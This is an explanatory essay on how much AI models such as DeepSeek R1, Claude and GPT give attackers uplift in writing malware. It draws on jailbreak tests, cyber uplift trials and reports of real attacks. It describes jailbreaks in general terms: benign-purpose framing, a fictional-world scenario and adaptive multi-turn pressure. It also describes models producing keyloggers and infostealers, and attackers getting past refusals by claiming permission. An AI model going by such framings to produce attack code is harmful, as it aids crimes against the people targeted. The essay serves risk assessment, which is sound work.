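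However, GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved developing exploits, programs that take advantage of flaws in other software. These tasks had no openly malicious framing. The model's refusals seem to have depended more on the stated purpose of a request than on what the resulting code could do, and Tenable had got its keylogger from R1 by claiming a harmless purpose. CAISI described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals altogether.

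Closed models are also vulnerable to jailbreaks. In May 2026, Cisco published another jailbreak test, covering 15 closed models. All were from American companies, so Cisco had no national motive to make them look bad. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared single harmful requests with conversations in which the attacker could adapt after each reply.

Repeated pressure raised the attack success rate from 2% to 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, from 3% to 25% for GPT-5.4 and from 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro. Across all 15 models, the rate in conversations ranged from 8% to 88%. Amazon's three Nova models had lower rates in conversations than on single requests.

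xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest rate, 88%, with reasoning turned off. Turning reasoning on cut the rate to 43%, which doesn't fit well with Cisco's earlier suggestion that training a model to reason may weaken its safeguards. Reasoning may help some models notice an attack, but R1 could also fail in the reasoning it published.

These percentages are not directly comparable with R1's 100% in Cisco's first test, because the requests and methods were different. Conley and Chang chose difficult prompts and tested the models without the extra filters that a finished product might have. They also warned that the results do not estimate how often attacks succeed in practice. But the range is wide enough to rule out a simple division between weak Chinese models and strong American ones. Tests that send one request at a time are also limited, since many real users, like Tenable, keep talking to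 the model after it refuses.

These tests all measure whether a model is willing to help, whereas the Chinese company Moonshot has tried to make its model less able to help. In October 2026 it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion parameters, after removing material about cyberattacks from its training so that a jailbreak would have no such knowledge to bring out. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot removed the material from both the training text and the reinforcement learning environments, while keeping general coding skills.

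UK AISI and CAISI, government testers in Britain and the United States, jointly examined the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

Moonshot's cuts modestly reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%. The cuts roughly doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model was still far more capable than K3, which solved 33.3%. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test.

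Moonshot had commercial and political reasons to advertise the cuts. The cuts let it present its model as more responsible than a rival's, and AsiaOne reported that a week earlier China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware. Still, the company gave up some performance on a test where AI developers usually want high scores.

Removing this material would probably do less to prevent the kind of code Tenable obtained. Finding and exploiting an unknown flaw takes specialised knowledge, but a basic keylogger reads the keyboard and basic ransomware encrypts files, and legitimate software routinely does both. A model that keeps its general coding skills would still have most of what it needs to write them.

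## How much such code helps an attacker

A model that agrees to write malware may still give an attacker little uplift, which is the difference between two chances of success:

uplift = chance of success with the model and the internet − chance of success with the internet alone

In a made-up example, suppose 200 beginners each have a day to build a working keylogger. Of the 100 who can use R1 and the internet, 30 succeed, compared with 22 of the 100 who have only the internet. The uplift from R1 is 30% − 22% = 8 percentage points. Someone who saw only the first group might credit R1 with all 30 keyloggers, although about 22 of those people would probably have succeeded without it.

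Tenable measured neither term, since it reported neither a success rate with R1 nor any attempt without it.

How much R1 helps an attacker also depends on what it is compared with. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines the marginal risk of releasing a model openly as the risk it adds beyond that of existing alternatives, including closed models. If ChatGPT would have written the same keylogger, R1's release added little risk, even if AI as a whole added a lot.

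*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates efficacy uplift (a better chance that an attack succeeds) from volume uplift (the ability to launch more attacks) and target uplift (the ability to go after larger and better-defended victims). It separates them because an attack's chance of success doesn't measure how many people the attacker targets, or which ones. A criminal who prepares attacks in half the time might have no better chance of success with each one but reach twice as many people.

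### Arguments about R1's code

The argument that R1 really helps beginners relies on Tenable's remark that it provides a useful collection of techniques and search terms. Someone who doesn't know the parts of a keylogger can't search for them, and R1's reasoning trace listed them in a sensible order. Itamar Golan, the head of the security company Prompt Security, went further. He told SC Media that virtually anyone could now become a hacker with AI tools, and that DeepSeek could generate working ransomware "with minimal effort".

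*Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly claims that DeepSeek lets people without technical expertise generate "fully functional malware from scratch". Tenable's results contradict both claims, at least for R1, since none of the ransomware R1 wrote compiled without manual editing. The commentary also cites the security company Check Point's finding that criminals were using DeepSeek to make infostealers, programs that collect passwords and other sensitive data. That finding doesn't show that the criminals lacked expertise.

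R1's code would probably help skilled programmers by saving them time, since someone who could already write a keylogger might find it quicker to correct R1's draft than to start from nothing. Trey Ford, the chief information security officer at Bugcrowd, told Security Magazine that AI would enable "a new generation of developers", both well-meaning and malicious.

Marcus Hutchins, a malware researcher at the security company Expel, argued in an April 2026 interview, published as Expel's *AI malware*, that someone might be writing malware faster with AI but that this had no "meaningful impact on the target's end". In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), he added that criminals had been automating their hacking attempts for decades. His comments concern AI-written malware in general, not Tenable's test. They are most persuasive for criminals who already have working malware but need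 something else, such as access to victims' computers.

Another argument against uplift is that similar code is already public. In *Generative AI in Cyber Security*, drsezzer breaks malware down by function and says a model's training data probably contains examples of each, from sources such as hacker forums, academic papers and security courses. A model may still be easier to use than those sources, because it can combine examples, adapt them to a request and answer questions. But R1 did not supply a program that ran, and a beginner who found a published keylogger might well have had one. It isn't obvious that R1 was better than a search engine for this task in March 2025.

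The need for skilled repairs was a strong objection to claims about R1, but that objection has weakened as models have improved. Casey Ellis of Bugcrowd said of Tenable's results that it was "only a matter of time" before the tools became more sophisticated, and by 2026 they had. Unlike R1, a coding agent can run programs as well as write them, so it can compile its own code, read the error messages and try again.

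Writing the program is only one step in an attack. The keylogger Tenable published saved its log on the victim's computer and could not send it anywhere. An attacker would have to get the program onto that computer, keep antivirus software from removing it, retrieve the log and profit from what it contained.

Making one step of an attack easier may change little if another step is the bottleneck, and phishing seems to be an example. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), Lukošiūtė and Swanda of Cisco note that the FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group recorded a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service offering free domain names. The two researchers infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited phishing, though they acknowledge that slow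 adoption of AI could also explain the figures.

Ransomware victims pay only if they expect to get their files back. The Hacker News' *Why AI does not need to be innovative* (2026) argues that established gangs probably regard unreliable AI-written encryption as a liability, since one program that permanently destroys files makes other victims less willing to pay. The gangs also may not need better code. *Beyond the Hype*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says innovation in ransomware has come largely from new business strategies rather than technical capabilities.

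Neither point protects victims from an attacker who doesn't care about reputation. The Hacker News mentions a newer group, 0APT, that already cheats both its victims and other criminals. A faulty program can also destroy someone's files without earning its author anything.

Models can now help with the other steps too. In 2026 Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity and found that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. Anthropic selected accounts with enough detail to assess, so they may not be typical of all the accounts it banned for this.

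### Cato's password stealer

Five days after Tenable's post, the security company Cato Networks published a test that seemed to answer the question about beginners. *The Rise of the Zero-Knowledge Threat Actor* (2025) reports that a researcher with no experience writing malware got DeepSeek, Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT to write programs that steal passwords saved in the Chrome browser.

The researcher, Vitaly Simonovich, used a jailbreak based on an elaborate fictional world. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researcher Proves GenAI Tools Can Develop Google Chrome Infostealers* lists the models as R1, DeepSeek-V3, Copilot and GPT-4o. Simonovich set up a test copy of Chrome with fake credentials in its password manager and got each of the four models to write an infostealer. The magazine reproduced output only from GPT-4o's version, and Cato withheld the full code, so outsiders can't check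 how well R1's version worked.

Cato concluded that "any individual, anywhere" could now launch attacks on companies with off-the-shelf tools. It based this on one person, Simonovich, who studies cyberattacks for a living. Simonovich had not written malware before but, unlike most beginners, would have known what an infostealer should do, how to set up a safe test and how to judge the result.

As with Tenable's test, one success doesn't show how often people would succeed. It could happen even if only 5% of security professionals could get a working program this way. Cato also did not report a comparison with someone using only the internet.

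The test shows that people can sometimes produce malware without experience of writing it. It also weakens the argument that R1 posed a special danger, because two American products wrote the same kind of program. Cato sells network security to companies, and "zero-knowledge threat actor" is a slogan that describes Simonovich poorly.

### Trials with a comparison group

In 2024, Meta ran an early trial of whether its Llama 3 405B model helps people carry out cyberattacks. According to *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), the participants were 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in offensive security and half technical staff without that background. Each spent an hour on a simulated attack with a search engine, then an hour on another with a search engine and the model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that neither group gained significantly from the model.

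Everyone worked without the model first, so practice or tiredness could have affected their results in the second hour. Meta's novices also had to be familiar with the Linux command line, which makes them more capable than the people with "little to no coding experience" in Tenable's press release.

The research organisation RAND ran a better trial for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). RAND randomly gave about half of the 157 participants access to leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, while the others worked without AI. The participants attempted three chains of tasks, each covering an attack from beginning to end.

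On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the differences were not statistically significant, but with so few people of each skill level in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the models seemed to give people basic skills or the motivation to continue. This fits Tenable's suggestion that R1 could introduce beginners to the subject. Refusals slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. R1's weaker refusals might have delayed them less, but its answers would probably have been less useful.

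RAND's result was out of date within months. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they mainly helped by dealing with programs that had stopped responding.

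This is a large change from R1, which could not correct four errors in a short program. Claude Code carried out the attacks itself instead of leaving the user to follow its advice, as a 2025 chatbot did. However, the challenges had no active defenders. Sperisen and colleagues also did not recruit novices for the second test, but inferred that beginners who could install the software could repeat the results.

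Two studies of hacking contests suggest that skill still mattered when people used AI. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day contest in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams became more productive with AI, while less skilled teams did worse. The groups were so unequal in size that teams probably chose whether to use AI, which would make the comparison less reliable than a randomised one. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed 41 contestants who had an AI assistant and found that novices' weak prompts led to errors and failed attempts.

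A recent biology experiment shows how to measure beginners' performance with and without AI, the two terms of the uplift equation. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. They blocked AI tools for the first group, gave both groups eight weeks in the same laboratory, and had assessors judge the results without knowing who had used AI. They registered their main measure in advance, so they could not later switch to one that gave more favorable results.

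Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it:

uplift = 4/77 − 5/76 ≈ 0.052 − 0.066 = −0.014

The difference of about −1.4 percentage points could easily be due to chance. But the people with AI tended to get further through the individual steps, so counting only finished work may have hidden some benefit.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect for work done on a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Writing malware is also computer work, so this result may be a better guide to it than the laboratory trial, though the trial shows that good answers don't guarantee success at the whole task.

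A similar trial of R1 would randomly assign beginners to use either R1 and a search engine or a search engine alone, then have independent programmers test what they produced. None of the cyber trials did this for keyloggers or ransomware. Such a trial would now be mainly of historical interest, since beginners can use much better models than R1.

### Attacks that used AI

Records of real attacks show what criminals do with models, but not what they would have done without them. In the recorded case closest to Tenable's test, Anthropic reported in August 2025 that someone selling ransomware had relied on its model Claude to build it. Claude supplied programming skill that the seller appeared to lack. But a person without that skill could also have bought or copied someone else's ransomware, and Anthropic could not observe whether this seller would have done so without Claude.

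Forrester's *Vibe Hacking And No-Code Ransomware* describes other criminals in Anthropic's report who used Claude to check stolen credit cards, build profiles of victims and write scam messages. These tasks need little programming skill, so Claude probably helped by letting the criminals work faster and on a larger scale.

Cisco's Talos research group obtained more direct evidence by collecting the prompt logs that AI tools had left on attackers' computers. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) reports that attackers used the models to write malicious software, expand criminal operations and look for security flaws. Refusals rarely stopped them. Most attackers claimed to have permission, and one switched to an uncensored model.

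Among the attackers Talos studied, existing skill largely determined what they achieved. Advanced users built sophisticated tools. Unskilled users put together malicious programs that ran but did little, and they struggled to improve them. Even that was more than R1 produced without help in Tenable's test, where its code did not run until it was fixed. Talos could study only attackers who had left logs behind, and more careful ones may have been more skilled.

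Reports from the summer of 2026 link DeepSeek's newer models to experienced Chinese hackers. The security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong containing attack programs, activity logs and code stolen from victims. According to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026), the attackers used Claude Code and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to rework exploits, find ways around defences and create phishing pages. They broke into government systems in Thailand and Afghanistan. Two weeks later, Poireault's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) described a Chinese-speaking attacker who had used DeepSeek's models to coordinate attacks on Asian organisations.

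In August, the Taiwanese research company TeamT5 said that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI to do routine tasks and develop advanced malware. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) describes the hackers as experienced, so AI seems to have helped capable attackers carry out more attacks rather than given beginners a new ability. The reported increase is also the best evidence against Hutchins's view that AI has not greatly increased the number of attacks.

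TeamT5's figure compares the groups' activity before and after they adopted AI, so other changes, such as new orders or more staff, could account for part of the increase. The company also could not always identify the model. Its chief analyst, Charles Li, said that Chinese hackers favoured DeepSeek because it was fairly capable, lightly restricted on cyber tasks and cheap. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026), summarising the Bloomberg article, adds that they kept using it even though Moonshot's Kimi K3 was more capable.

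AI probably contributed little to the ransomware used in an attack on British schools in September 2026. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, an investigation for the security company Bitdefender, Baciu attributes the attack to an affiliate of the 3AM gang, meaning a partner who carries out attacks with the gang's software. Apart from the program that encrypted files, the attacker used ordinary Windows tools and a few public hacking tools, none of them new.

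Baciu inferred from the attacker's timing that a model had helped. After a failed command, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether the attacker had changed one detail or rewritten the whole command. A person would normally need longer for a rewrite. Moving on to a new task took minutes, which suggests that a person chose each task and a model dealt with the errors. The model probably helped the attacker persist with tedious configuration work, including connecting the schools' separate networks. Baciu could not identify the model or rule out that a person had copied commands to and from a chatbot.

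The affiliate presumably had working ransomware from the start, so a model that could write more of it would have added little. In this case AI seems to have helped with the work that comes after writing the malware, and Tenable's test did not cover that work.

These cases don't show how common such use is, because investigators looked for AI or selected attacks that appeared to involve it. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh studied cybercrime communities more broadly and found that members had made little use of AI tools. Many members were worried about losing their day jobs in IT to AI. The researchers warned that such job losses could push them further into crime.
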